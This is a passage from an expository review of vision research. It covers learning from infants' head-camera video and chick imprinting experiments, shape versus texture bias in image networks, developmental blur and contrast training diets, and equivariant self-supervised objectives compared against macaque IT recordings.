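What infants see also changes with age, and in 2023 Saber Sheybani, Linda Smith, Justin Wood and colleagues tested whether the order matters. They sorted infants' head-camera videos by age and trained several kinds of self-supervised network on the age groups in different orders. Networks that started with the youngest infants' videos did best on later tasks. The researchers traced this advantage to the slow changes and simple scenes in those videos.

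Infants who cannot yet crawl see the same thing for a long time, often a face or the ceiling. In video recorded from their viewpoint, neighbouring frames therefore nearly always show the same thing, and the visible patches largely determine what is in the patches hidden from the network. This probably gives the network regularities it can learn instead of noise early in training, when its features are still poor. The cameras also record sharper and more colourful pictures than young infants see, so the infants' own input is even simpler.

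Yu and colleagues cite another study by Sheybani's group, which found that the content of what toddlers see also changes more slowly than it does for adults.

Aw and colleagues found no such benefit from order. They trained a network in a single pass through 132 hours of video from one child, ordered by the child's age and shuffled only within windows of five minutes, 30 minutes or a day. It did about as well as a network trained on the same video in random order. This result is useful because networks often forget earlier material when training data arrive in sequence. But the child was already nine months old when the recordings began, so the test left out the early months in which Sheybani and colleagues would expect most of the benefit. The two studies also used different training objectives, and starting with the youngest infants may help only some methods.

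### Chicks and networks in the same chamber

Justin Wood's group can control everything a newborn chick sees, which nobody can do with an infant. Chicks can walk soon after hatching, and they imprint, meaning they stay close to the first conspicuous moving object they see. The researchers raise each chick in a bare chamber with display screens for walls. At first the chick sees only one object, a virtual one shown on a screen from a limited range of angles. Later, one screen shows that object from a new angle while the other shows an unfamiliar object. A chick that spends more time near its original object has recognised it, without any training or reward. Wood reported in 2013 that chicks could do this.

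The group built a copy of the chamber in a video game engine to test whether a network could learn as much from the same input. An artificial agent moved through it and recorded images from its viewpoint, and the researchers trained networks on those images alone. Lee, Gujarathi and Wood found in 2021 that convolutional networks could solve the chicks' recognition task.

Vision transformers were the harder case, because they are reputed to need enormous amounts of data. A transformer cuts the image into patches and, in its usual form, starts with no information about which patches are neighbours. In 2023 Lalit Pandey, Samantha Wood and Justin Wood trained transformers on images from the virtual chamber with contrastive learning through time, and these also learned to recognise the object from new viewpoints.

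So the chicks' success is not evidence that they hatch with knowledge of objects, or even with the assumptions built into convolution. Every version of the transformer experiment kept one assumption, slowness, and chicks seem to depend on it too. In 2016 Justin and Samantha Wood raised some chicks with a slowly rotating object and others with a faster one. The chicks raised with the slow object recognised it from new viewpoints, while the others mostly recognised only the views they had seen. If recognition across viewpoints were inborn, the speed should not have mattered.

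The experiments show that generic learning plus slowness is sufficient for this task, but they don't show that chicks learn that way. The task also favours slowness, because the chamber contains almost nothing except the object and no background competes with it. The researchers read the answer out of the network with a classifier trained on labelled images, whereas the chick had to act on its own representation. The chick also has an inborn bias that helps it learn, since imprinting keeps it near the object and gives it a steady supply of views.

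### The gap between networks and people

Networks keep up with newborn animals in a chamber with one object, but they are far behind people at recognising the variety of objects that people can. Schaumlöffel and colleagues put top-5 accuracy on ImageNet at barely more than 40% for networks and about 90% for people. Top-5 accuracy counts an answer as right if the correct category is among five guesses. The networks learn from human-like video without labels, and a linear probe is then trained on 1% of ImageNet's labels, or about 13 pictures per category.

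Estimates of how much video would close this gap vary widely. Orhan (2021), in *How much human-like visual experience do current self-supervised learning algorithms need*, extrapolated from networks trained on increasing amounts of video and estimated that it would take a million to a billion years of video. Orhan (2023), in *Scaling may be all you need for achieving human-level object recognition capacity*, reached almost the opposite conclusion by also enlarging the network and the images. He trained 78 masked autoencoders on between half an hour and 5,000 hours of video, about three quarters of it from Ego4D. The largest reached 59.8% top-5 accuracy with 1% of the labels and 71.4% with 2%. It beat the 40% figure partly because Orhan used the labels to fine-tune the network rather than only to train a linear probe.

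He then fitted a formula to the results:

accuracy = (a log n + b) × (c log d + e) × (f log r + g)

Here n is the hours of video, d the number of adjustable weights, r the number of pixels per image, and the other letters are constants chosen to fit the data. Because the three factors multiply, improving one increases the gain from improving the others. With the smallest network and low-resolution images, the formula still implies a million to 100 million years of video. With four times the video, weights and pixels of the largest network, it predicts 93.6% with 2% of the labels, but only 83.5% with 1%. That would take about 20,000 hours of video, which Orhan counts as 2.3 years at 24 hours a day, but which is closer to four and a half years of a child's waking life.

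These are extrapolations, and the human-level figure depends on the larger supply of labels. That supply is arguably fair, since the people who took the ImageNet test had spent years hearing the names of many of the objects. The gap between networks and people is larger on distorted images, such as silhouettes and noisy pictures, where people average 72.3%. The largest network reached only 39.0% on these even with the extra labels. According to the formula, it would get near human level only after a 25-fold increase in all three factors.

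### What the networks might be missing

Better gaze does not seem to be the answer for naming categories. In Schaumlöffel and colleagues' experiments, gaze-centred crops paired across time raised accuracy with 1% of ImageNet labels only from 19.2% to 20.3% with a ResNet50, and from 19.5% to 20.1% with a vision transformer. (These figures count only the first guess.)

The amount of data matters. Orhan and Lake point out that SAYCam contains about 40 days of visual experience, roughly a hundredth of what a developmentally realistic test would need. But in Orhan's formula, accuracy grows only with the logarithm of the hours of data, and in Vong and Lake's study, more data from the same child added little.

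The comparison between frames and photographs suggests that variety might matter more, yet a child sees few places and mostly the same few things. The useful kind of variety may be many views of one object. In *Reverse-engineer the Distributional Structure of Infant Egocentric Views*, Tsutsui and Crandall (2021) found that children's views of the toys they attend to are more varied than adults' views. Image classifiers trained on data that imitated the children's distribution generalised better, including on ordinary third-person pictures. *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* also seeks to explain infants' efficient learning by their repeated views of individual objects.

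Action is the least tested possibility. A child decides what to pick up and when to turn it, while a network trained on the child's video only sees the results of those decisions. Orhan and Lake think that a network able to choose its own views might learn more from the same number of hours. If so, current results underestimate what generic learning can do.

The best recent evidence for a missing prior comes from Aw and colleagues. Their network receives one video frame and a tenth of the patches of a second frame, taken a fraction of a second later, and learns to predict the rest. After training on BabyView, without labels for either task, it could judge which of two points was farther away more than 90% of the time and outlined objects about as well as some systems trained on human-drawn outlines. To find an object's outline, the researchers shift one patch of the object and see which other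 pixels the network predicts will move with it. A network trained on the 132 hours from a single child did about as well on most tasks.

Performance depended on two built-in choices. It dropped substantially when the researchers hid the same share of both frames instead of showing the first in full. It also dropped when they kept the training but replaced the patch-shifting method with simple feature matching. Aw and colleagues argue that evolution could supply a scaffold consisting of an architecture, a learning rule and a few short procedures for using what the network has learned, while experience supplies the content. A scaffold of that size would fit through Zador's genomic bottleneck.

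But their network does not learn categories, which is what the ImageNet comparison measures. With the right objective, a few hundred hours of a child's video may be enough to learn motion, depth and the boundaries of objects. People who can tell that a picture shows a barn spider have also had years of learning from other people's words, and Lin and colleagues' results suggest that networks cannot yet learn much from those words as infants hear them.

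## Shape over texture: restyled images and blurred early vision

People classify objects mainly by shape, and children seem to do so from about the age of two. A child who has learned the word "cup" will use it for a glass cup, a tin cup and a cup in a line drawing. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) found that the convolutional neural networks (CNNs) of the time relied mostly on texture, the pattern that repeats across a surface, such as fur or elephant skin. Many researchers had assumed that these networks also relied on shape, combining edges into parts and parts into whole shapes.

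### The cue-conflict test

Their test uses pictures in which shape and texture point to different answers. They started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 photographs of textures, covering 16 categories such as cat, elephant, car and clock. They then used style transfer, which redraws one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 combinations. One has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. All four networks in the study had recognised every original photograph, so a failure to recognise the original cat cannot explain why a network answers "elephant".

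Human participants saw each picture for a fraction of a second and then clicked on one of 16 icons. Their instructions were neutral between shape and texture. The shape-bias score is

shape bias = shape answers ÷ (shape answers + texture answers)

If an observer sees 100 such pictures and names the shape in 60, the texture in 20 and something else in 20, the score is 60 ÷ (60 + 20), or 75%. It leaves out the 20 answers that match neither cue.

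People scored 95.9%. ResNet50 scored 22.1%, and the other three networks scored between 17.2% (VGG-16) and 42.9% (AlexNet). When the researchers told another ten people to ignore the shape and name the texture, those people still gave many shape answers.

### Training on repainted photographs

Networks probably prefer texture in part because it is enough to do well on ImageNet. Geirhos and colleagues tested a network that can only combine evidence from patches 9 pixels wide, far too small to show the outline of a cat. Its top five guesses included the right category for 70% of ImageNet photographs.

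They therefore made a version of ImageNet in which texture did not predict the label, using a program to repaint each photograph in the style of a painting chosen at random from about 79,000. This keeps the large shapes but replaces textures such as fur and bark with brushwork. The patch-based network, trained and tested on these images, reached only 10% accuracy. A ResNet50 trained on them had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% when trained on the original ImageNet.

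The next table gives the costs and benefits for ResNet50. Corruption error combines 15 kinds of image damage, and lower is better.

| Training images | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet (%) | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1 | 76.7 |
| Repainted | 60.2 | 77.3 |
| Both | 74.6 | 69.3 |
| Both, then ordinary again | 76.7 | 73.8 |

The network trained only on repainted pictures was no more robust on this benchmark than the ordinary one, despite its much stronger shape bias. It handled noise better but blur much worse. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that it came to depend on sharp edges because paintings contain a lot of fine detail. On a separate set of distortions, including low contrast and several kinds of noise, it beat the ordinary network on nearly everything except blur. Training on a mixture of both kinds of picture gave the best corruption score but slightly lowered accuracy.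 After further training on ordinary photographs, that network was slightly more accurate than the ordinary one and a better starting point for locating objects in pictures.

### How random crops push networks towards texture

Training on repainted images can change a network's texture bias, but people don't learn to see from such images. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, looked for the cause of the bias in ordinary training.

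They first checked whether convolutional networks find shape hard to learn. Some of their pictures showed a large letter built from small copies of another letter, so that the "shape" and the "texture" were equally difficult. Networks trained to name the large letter did at least as well as those trained to name the small ones, so the architecture does not prevent a network from classifying by shape.

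Standard random cropping contributes to texture bias. A tight crop cuts through the outline of a large object but keeps texture such as fur. Training ResNet50 on central crops instead raised its shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%, but lowered ImageNet accuracy from 76.6% to 70.7%.

The researchers then kept random crops and added other alterations one by one, so each row of the table includes all the changes above it. The last column is accuracy on hand-drawn sketches of the ImageNet categories.

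| Change to training | Shape bias (%) | ImageNet (%) | Sketches (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard random crops | 19.5 | 76.6 | 22.4 |
| Colour distortion | 25.8 | 76.9 | 28.1 |
| Blur | 30.7 | 76.8 | 29.0 |
| Noise | 36.1 | 75.9 | 29.8 |
| Crops keep at least 64% of the picture instead of 8% | 48.7 | 73.5 | 30.9 |
| Alterations applied more often | 55.2 | 72.0 | 30.4 |
| Training three times as long | 62.2 | 71.1 | 30.5 |

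Gentler cropping increased shape bias the most. The final network classified by shape most of the time without training on restyled images, but its ImageNet accuracy fell by 5.5 points. Nearly all the improvement on sketches came from the early steps, mostly from colour distortion. The last two steps raised shape bias by 13.5 points but didn't improve results on sketches.

Changes to the objective and the architecture mattered less. SimCLR had a shape bias of 37.0%, compared with 21.9% for a network trained with labels in the usual way. But a network trained with labels and SimCLR's image alterations reached 40.4%, so the alterations probably account for SimCLR's higher shape bias. CORnet-S, which was designed to resemble the primate ventral stream, scored only 20.3%. Replacing convolution with attention, the mechanism used in transformers, made almost no difference.

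Hermann and colleagues also found that networks with a texture bias still represent shape. They froze AlexNet and trained linear probes on one of its convolutional layers, using the cue-conflict pictures. The probes identified the shape in 77.9% of cases and the texture in 65.6%. Shape was harder to read out from AlexNet's final layers, so the network seems to discard some shape information there.

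### Doubts about the test

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), Burgert, Stoll and colleagues argue that the cue-conflict test measures which cue is more conspicuous, and that this may not be the cue a network needs on ordinary photographs. Style transfer spreads the texture over both the object and the background, so the texture fills more of the picture. The icons people clicked were silhouettes, which may have biased them towards shape.

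They preferred to remove one cue at a time and measure how much accuracy fell. To disrupt shape, they cut each picture into a grid of tiles and shuffled them. A 3 by 3 grid breaks up the overall outline, and a 6 by 6 grid also breaks up parts such as ears and wheels. To reduce texture, they smoothed the surfaces while keeping strong edges. The table gives the percentage of normal accuracy that remained.

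| Observer | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Smoothed texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 |
| ResNet50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 |
| CLIP (vision transformer) | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 |

A network that relied mainly on texture should cope with shuffled tiles, which leave texture intact, and fail on smoothed pictures. The basic ResNet50 did the opposite. Burgert and colleagues conclude that it depends on local shape, and that better training reduces this dependence. However, the smoothing reduced their measures of fine detail by only about half, so the networks may have used the remaining texture.

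In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) criticise both the pictures and the score. Many of the pictures are hard to recognise. When the researchers let ImageNet-trained convolutional networks answer with any of their categories, the networks named the shape in 4% of the pictures and the texture in 21%. The score hides these failures because it is a ratio. A network that names the shape in 6 pictures out of 100 and the texture in 2 scores 75%, the same as an observer that names them in 60 and 20. A network's score can even rise because it has become worse at recognising textures.

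Kim and colleagues made pictures that contain only a shape or only a texture, and scored how high the correct answer ranked among all the network's possible answers. ResNet50 had almost no preference on this test, with a texture share of 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the older pictures. But they built the set from categories with an especially recognisable shape or texture. The pictures also don't force a choice between the two, so the test measures which cues a network can use, not which one it follows when they conflict, as the older test did. People and networks still give very different answers to the cat with elephant skin, so the original finding stands, though "texture bias" is too simple a description of how the networks recognise ordinary photographs.

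### Starting life with blurred vision

The images people see early in life also differ from the ones networks train on, because newborns' vision is blurred, low in contrast and weakly coloured. Yoshihara, Fukiage and Nishida (2023) note in *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans* that acuity takes a few years to approach the adult level.

In 2018 Lukas Vogelsang and colleagues proposed that newborns' blurred vision is useful. A blurred image has no fine detail, so the visual system has to combine light over large areas to recognise anything. If sharp images came first, small details might be enough, and the system would have less need to learn the larger pattern. As evidence, they cited children born with cataracts (clouded lenses), some of whom have lasting trouble after surgery recognising things by their overall arrangement, such as the spacing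 of the features in a face. These children's eyes mature behind the cataract, so their first clear images are sharper than a newborn's. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the children also spent months or years with hardly any patterned vision, which could cause the trouble by itself.

The researchers tested the idea by training networks to recognise faces. *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction* (2025), by some of the same researchers, summarises their finding that networks trained on blurred images and then on sharp ones developed first-layer filters that covered larger areas. These networks also generalised better across levels of blur than networks trained on several other schedules. Gal Katzhendler and Daphna Weinshall challenged the idea as early as 2019 in a reply titled *Potential upside of high initial visual acuity*.

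Faces may also be a special case. In 2021 Hojin Jang and Frank Tong trained networks on blurred and then gradually sharper pictures of either faces or objects. The networks trained on faces stayed robust to blur, but those trained on objects lost their robustness once the images became sharp. Jang and Tong concluded that blurry vision in infancy cannot by itself explain why adults recognise blurred objects.

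For object recognition, mixing blurred and sharp pictures throughout training may work better than putting the blurred ones first. In *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur* (2024), Jang and Tong randomly applied one of five levels of blur, from none to strong, to each training picture, based on the blurred periphery of adult vision. This training made networks more robust, strengthened their shape bias and made their responses more similar to recordings from macaque visual cortex. Yoshihara and colleagues found a modest increase in shape bias from both mixing and a blurred-to-sharp schedule.

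Jinsi, Henderson and Tarr (2023), in *Early experience with low-pass filtered images facilitates visual category learning*, found that networks learned everyday categories better when the training images began blurred and gradually sharpened, but only when the images were greyscale.

### The developmental visual diet

Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, suspected that earlier studies had copied too little of infant vision. Most had used one or a few fixed levels of blur and left out contrast and colour. The researchers combined decades of measurements of human vision from birth to age 25 into three smooth curves, and used these to degrade the training images. Each pass through the training data represents a fixed number of months of life, so at two months per pass, the 25 years take 150 passes.

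The acuity curve sets the amount of blur. Acuity is usually written as a fraction, where 20/600 means that a person must stand 20 feet away to see what someone with normal sight sees from 600 feet. The blur width, in pixels, is

σ = 4 × (20/600) × w ÷ (100 × x)

Here w is the width of the image in pixels and x is the acuity at the simulated age. For an image 224 pixels wide, an acuity of 20/600, roughly a newborn's, gives a blur of about 9 pixels. At 20/100 the blur is 1.5 pixels, and at 20/20 it is 0.3 pixels, which is hardly visible.

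The contrast curve removes faint parts of the image. A standard calculation, the Fourier transform, describes an image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad bands of light and dark to fine ripples, each with a certain power. The program deletes every wave whose power is below

threshold = β × P × (1 − C) ÷ max(t/λ, 1)

P is the power of the strongest wave, C is contrast sensitivity at the simulated age as a share of the adult level, and t is the age in months. The researchers set β, the strictness at birth, and λ, which makes the threshold fall faster at later ages. In the main version β is 0.0001, so for a newborn, with C close to 0, the step removes any wave with less than a ten-thousandth of the power of the strongest one. Even this low threshold is strict, because most of a photograph's power is in its broad patches of light and dark. The threshold falls to half its newborn value or less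 by the time C reaches half the adult level, and to zero at the adult level. Blur removes all fine detail, but this step removes weak patterns at any scale and can leave a strong, sharp edge in place.

The colour curve mixes the image with a grey copy of itself:

image = (1 − S) × grey copy + S × colour original

S rises from 0 at birth to 1 in adulthood. A red pixel with red, green and blue values of 200, 40 and 40 has a grey copy with the value 88. When S is 0.25, the result is one quarter the original pixel and three quarters the grey copy, which gives 116, 76 and 76, a dull pinkish grey.

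### What the diet changed

Lu and colleagues trained ResNet50 on ecoset, which has 1.5 million labelled pictures in 565 everyday categories. With ordinary training, the network had a shape bias of 0.34 and an accuracy of 63.0%. A fast version of the diet, at four months per pass, raised the shape bias to 0.70 and accuracy to 65.0%. The main version, at two months per pass, reached a shape bias of 0.83 but lost 4.3 points of accuracy. The slowest, at one month per pass, reached 0.90, close to the adult average of 0.96 and within the range of young children. The same approach raised the shape bias of eight other architectures, including vision transformers, and of networks trained without labels.

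Because the score has the problems described above, another test is more convincing. It uses pictures of scenes, such as a forest or a market, whose overall layout forms the shape of an object, such as a cat or a guitar. Ordinary ResNet50 identified the hidden shape in 8.7% of cases, and training on the slowest version of the diet raised this to 36.2%. GPT-4o, a large commercial model from 2024, reached 15.2% when it had to choose among the 1,000 ImageNet categories. A network trained on repainted pictures reached 14.3% despite a high shape bias, so a good score on the cue-conflict test does not guarantee that a network can recognise a shape spread across a scene.

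The diet also made networks more robust. With the strongest noise, blur and weather effects, the main version was about twice as accurate as the ordinary network, and with faults such as missing pixels and heavy compression it was three to four times as accurate. Against one standard white-box attack, accuracy rose from 11% to 39%. But this attack was very weak, changing each pixel by at most about a quarter of one brightness level out of 255, far less than the four levels that defeated VOneNet. Networks trained on attacked images also resisted this kind of attack, but they were less robust to random noise than the diet-trained networks and took 4.6 times as long to train.

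Most of the gain in shape bias came from contrast. Lu and colleagues trained a network on each combination of the three curves:

| Parts of the diet | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| None | 0.34 |
| Acuity only | 0.41 |
| Acuity and colour | 0.44 |
| Contrast only | 0.73 |
| All three | 0.85 |

Contrast also contributed most to robustness, while acuity and colour helped mainly with compression and some kinds of blur. Most earlier studies had copied the blur of early vision, which has little effect on its own, and this helps explain their mixed results. The researchers suggest that contrast matters because strong, coarse patterns carry an object's overall structure, while weak ones carry little more than texture. They trained only one network per combination, so the small differences between acuity and colour are uncertain, but the gap between contrast and the other two is too large to be due to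 chance in a single run.

To test whether the order mattered, Lu and colleagues trained another network on the same levels of degradation in random order. From a simulated age of about 20 months, the network with the natural order had the stronger shape bias. This is better evidence for a developmental sequence than the blur studies offer, but it does not establish that robustness also depends on order. Lu and colleagues also used random blur as an ordinary augmentation throughout, for both the diet and the standard network. Jang and Tong's object networks forgot how to handle blur, and this augmentation may have prevented that here. The shape bias was about the same without it.

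The diet was applied to still photographs, but infants see a continuous scene. In *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, Cai and Lin (2026) trained networks without labels on video that began grey and blurred and gradually gained colour and sharpness, with neighbouring frames kept close in time. Networks given this stage before standard self-supervised training recognised objects and judged depth better than networks given the standard training alone. The gains held for videos of single objects and for video from infants' head cameras. An earlier version of the study (2025) reports that the colour, acuity and time stages each made networks more robust to damaged images.

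### Large models in 2025 and 2026

Large models rely less on texture than the networks of 2018 did. In the tile-shuffling test of Burgert and colleagues, CLIP was closest to people. Kim and colleagues found a consistent preference for shape in OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, and in DINOv2, a family of vision transformers trained without labels on 142 million photographs. Vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures, also lean towards shape by default. According to *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024), they usually give much the same answers to a neutral question as to one about shape, but a question about texture can shift their answers.

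Vision-language models still differ from people in how they weigh coarse and fine information. In *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) combined the coarse structure of one photograph with the fine detail of another and asked people and open-weight models what they saw. People named the coarse object 79.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% for InternVL3.5-8B, 55.8% for Qwen3.5-9B and 44.1% for Gemma-4-12B. The human figure depends partly on how large the picture appears, because fine detail disappears at a distance. The models also differed in which kind of information they favoured.

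Asking the models directly to name the coarse object raised these figures only slightly, to 56–68%. The researchers then trained a few extra inputs to the vision part of each model and left everything else unchanged. With these inputs, they could steer the answers towards either kind of information 87–99% of the time. So a preference learned in training can be hard to change with instructions even when a little further training will change it.

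### Whether shape bias predicts robustness

Geirhos and colleagues attributed human robustness to shape, which stays stable when rain or noise disturbs a surface. If they are right, strengthening a network's shape bias should make it more robust, but later tests mostly contradict this. Mummadi and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, trained networks on outlines of objects, which strengthened their shape bias without consistently making them more robust. They attribute the benefit of training on restyled images to the variety of styles.

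Whether shape bias makes a network more robust also depends on how the images are altered. *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) reports that networks with a stronger shape bias usually perform better under changes of style and worse under noise. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, compared networks that had the same architecture but were trained differently. Shape bias did not explain how well these networks generalised, and the only consistent pattern was that networks with a stronger shape bias were less accurate on ordinary ImageNet pictures.

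When Kim and colleagues kept the training method fixed and compared architectures, they found the opposite pattern for accuracy, as Hermann and colleagues had among 16 accurate networks. On Kim and colleagues' own pictures, the more accurate networks were better at using both shape and texture. This fits the visual diet results, in which the version with the strongest shape bias was not the most accurate. It also fits ordinary experience, since a person may need to see the coat to tell two breeds of dog apart.

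Shape is also the wrong cue to favour for some tasks. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet50 on medical images and aerial photographs and removed one cue at a time. Many of the medical networks depended heavily on colour. Removing texture reduced accuracy much more in the aerial networks than in networks for everyday photographs, because a field or a housing estate has a characteristic texture but no fixed outline.

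## Predicting what changes instead of ignoring it

Training can remove useful information besides texture. Positive pairs often teach a network to discard an object's position, size and pose, which inferior temporal (IT) cortex keeps. Learning to recognise objects does not seem to remove this information from the brain. *Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex* (Sörensen, DiCarlo and Kar, 2026) compared three macaques trained to tell eight objects apart with three untrained ones. The trained monkeys' IT recordings contained more information about an object's position and size, as well as its identity. The two groups were different animals, so some of the difference may have existed before the training.

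### A shifted object in two codes

Suppose a network describes a picture of one object with two numbers. An invariant code might give (1, 0) for a cup and (0, 1) for a shoe, wherever the object is. An equivariant code might use the first number for identity (1 for a cup, −1 for a shoe) and the second for the object's distance from the left edge, as a fraction of the picture's width. A cup a fifth of the way across has the code (1, 0.2). Moving it right by 30% of the width changes its code to (1, 0.5), and the same move changes a shoe's code from (−1, 0.2) to (−1, 0.5).

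The equivariant code changes by (0, 0.3) in both cases, so the effect of the move does not depend on the object. One linear probe can identify the object from the first number, and another can read its position from the second. If the move raised the second number for cups and lowered it for shoes, the code would still contain position information, but no single linear probe could read it for both objects.

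If ordinary training treats the cup at 0.2 and the cup at 0.5 as a positive pair, the objective pulls their representations together until the second number no longer depends on position.

### Comparing the changes themselves

*Contrastive-Equivariant Self-Supervised Learning Improves Alignment with Primate Visual Area IT* (Yerxa, Feather and colleagues, 2024) adds an objective that preserves this information. At the start of each pass through the data, the program randomly splits the images into two halves and pairs each image in one half with an image in the other. It then draws two random alterations for each pair and applies each one separately to both images. For a pair showing a dog and a boat, it might make a bluish crop of the upper left of each image and a blurred crop of the middle of each.

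All four pictures go through the same encoder, a ResNet50, and then through two separate projection heads. The output of one head goes into an ordinary self-supervised loss, which pulls the two dogs together and the two boats together. For the other head, the program subtracts the vector for one dog from the vector for the other, and does the same for the boats. The two differences form a positive pair, because the same change of alteration produced both, and differences from other matches serve as the contrast. The total is

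loss = (1 − λ) × loss on the pictures + λ × the same loss on the differences

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the new term.

In the toy example, the codes for the cup and the shoe both change by (0, 0.3), so their differences match. The codes for two objects that moved left by 10% would each change by (0, −0.1). A fully invariant code would change by (0, 0) for every move, making all moves indistinguishable. This is collapse in the space of differences, and the remedies for ordinary collapse also prevent it.

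Training doesn't require labels for the alterations, only the information that two images received the same one. The method assumes that an alteration adds roughly the same vector to every representation, a simple special case of equivariance. Training takes about 10% longer.

Yerxa and colleagues trained 21 networks on ImageNet, combining seven values of λ from 0 to 0.5 with three base methods: SimCLR, Barlow Twins and MMCR. Like SimCLR, the last two train on altered copies, but they prevent collapse in other ways. With larger λ, a linear readout recovered the details of the alterations more accurately. The effects of cropping and colour changes also became more separate, though the objective did not directly require this.

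Brain-Score, a public benchmark, provided the comparison with the brain. It fits a weighted sum of a network's features to each recorded neuron's responses to some images, then measures how well the sum predicts responses to other images, correcting for noise in the recordings. For each base method and each of four sets of macaque IT recordings, at least one equivariant network scored higher than the invariant one. Changing λ affected the score about four times as much as changing the base method.

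The best network, Barlow Twins with λ set to 0.2, ranked tenth of about 250 on the public leaderboard. After 1,000 passes through the data instead of 100, it explained 53.55% of the variance and ranked first. Yerxa and colleagues gave only this network the longer training, so its first place partly reflects training time. The comparison across values of λ is better evidence because the networks differed in little else, though they mostly trained one network per setting.

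On ImageNet recognition, however, the equivariant networks were no more accurate than the invariant ones, and accuracy fell sharply when λ exceeded 0.5. Yerxa and colleagues also ran linear probes on six other datasets, including pets, flowers and food. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, from adding the new term with λ at 0.1.

| Base method | Trained on 100 ImageNet categories | Trained on all 1,000 |
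|---|---|---|
| MMCR | +3.0 | −0.2 |
| Barlow Twins | +0.5 | +0.4 |
| SimCLR | −0.1 | −1.0 |

With the smaller training set, accuracy rose in 14 of 18 comparisons, but most of the average gain came from MMCR. With the full set, it rose in 5 and fell in 9. Accuracy on Flowers, where colour matters, improved slightly with two of the three methods. Yerxa and colleagues suggest that the networks trained on all of ImageNet may already be near the ceiling on these tasks, or that keeping information about alterations may matter less when the training images are more varied. Either way, better recognition cannot explain the better match to IT.

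They also suggest replacing the altered copies with neighbouring video frames. Requiring the difference between the representations of successive frames to stay constant would straighten the path a video traces through the representation space, whereas requiring the representation to change slowly only shortens it. Temporal Difference in Vision, a method for learning from video, also models change.

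### When the network receives the action

An animal has more information than Yerxa and colleagues' networks, because its brain issues the commands that move its eyes and hands. Ghaemi, Muller and Bakhtiari (2025), in *seq-JEPA*, supply this information during training. The system processes a short sequence of views of one image or object:

1. An encoder turns each view into a representation.
2. The program attaches a description of the action that leads to the next view, such as a rotation or a shift of gaze.
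3. A small transformer combines the views and actions into one summary.
4. A predictor takes the summary and the next action, and predicts the representation of a view that the encoder has not processed.

A slowly updated teacher copy of the encoder provides the target, and the loss is 1 minus the cosine similarity between prediction and target.

This loss has no explicit equivariance term, but the system can predict how an object will look after a quarter turn only if the encoder records which way it faces now. The summary, by contrast, combines several views, which have little in common besides the object itself. In a test on rotating objects, Ghaemi and colleagues could recover little about rotation from the summary (R² = 0.14, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is always guessing the average).

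They tested the method on 3DIEBench, a set of rendered objects with known rotations. The table gives a linear probe's accuracy at naming the object and the R² for predicting the rotation between two views. The seq-JEPA networks were trained on sequences of three views and tested on sequences of five.

| Method | Object (%) | Rotation (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| BYOL, invariant | 82.9 | 0.12 |
| SimCLR, invariant | 81.1 | 0.35 |
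| SIE, equivariant | 77.5 | 0.58 |
| ContextSSL, equivariant | 80.4 | 0.74 |
| seq-JEPA | 87.4 | 0.71 |
| seq-JEPA without actions | 87.4 | 0.29 |

The earlier methods do well on one column or the other, and seq-JEPA does well on both. But its lead in object accuracy comes largely from the extra views, since the other methods' probes used a single image. With one view in training and testing, it reached 84.1%, about the same as the best earlier equivariant method (84.3%). Removing the actions did not lower object accuracy. The action information therefore helps the network learn pose, which other tasks may need, but does not help it classify objects.

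Ghaemi and colleagues got a different result with simulated eye movements. They cut patches 32 pixels wide from STL-10 photographs 96 pixels wide. A pretrained model of where people look chose the locations, and a rule prevented immediate returns to recent ones. The network trained on sequences of four patches and the shifts between them, with no colour distortion or other hand-picked edits. A linear probe reached 83.4% accuracy, or 84.1% when tested with six patches, compared with 85.2% for SimCLR trained on whole photographs with strong augmentation. Without the shifts, accuracy fell to 70.5%. Knowing where each patch lies may matter more here than in 3DIEBench because a small patch often shows only part of an object, while each 3DIEBench view shows the whole object.

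This is some of the better evidence that a biological signal can replace hand-picked augmentations, although the photographs are small and usually show one main object. The method did less well when the "actions" were the usual image edits. On CIFAR-100 it reached at most 60.2%, against 61–62% for the invariant methods, but it kept much more information about the edits. Ghaemi and colleagues suggest that a sequence helps recognition only when each view adds something new, such as another side of an object, and that a second colour jitter adds nothing new.

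### Predicting the next glimpse

*Predicting upcoming visual features during eye movements* (Thorat, Doerig and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar idea to scenes with many objects. Its Glimpse Prediction Networks trained on about 115,000 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. For each photograph, DeepGaze III, a model that predicts human eye movements, generated ten sequences of seven fixations, starting at the centre. Each glimpse covered about three degrees of the visual field around a fixation, much less than the gaze-centred crops that Yu and colleagues took from toddlers' video.

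A pretrained encoder turned each glimpse into a list of features, and the network learned to predict the features of the next glimpse. A contrastive loss pulled the prediction towards the true next glimpse and away from glimpses elsewhere in the same scene and in other scenes. The researchers trained four variants. The first received only the current glimpse, and the second also received the direction and length of the coming saccade. The third was recurrent, carrying a memory from one glimpse to the next, and the fourth had both the saccade and the memory.

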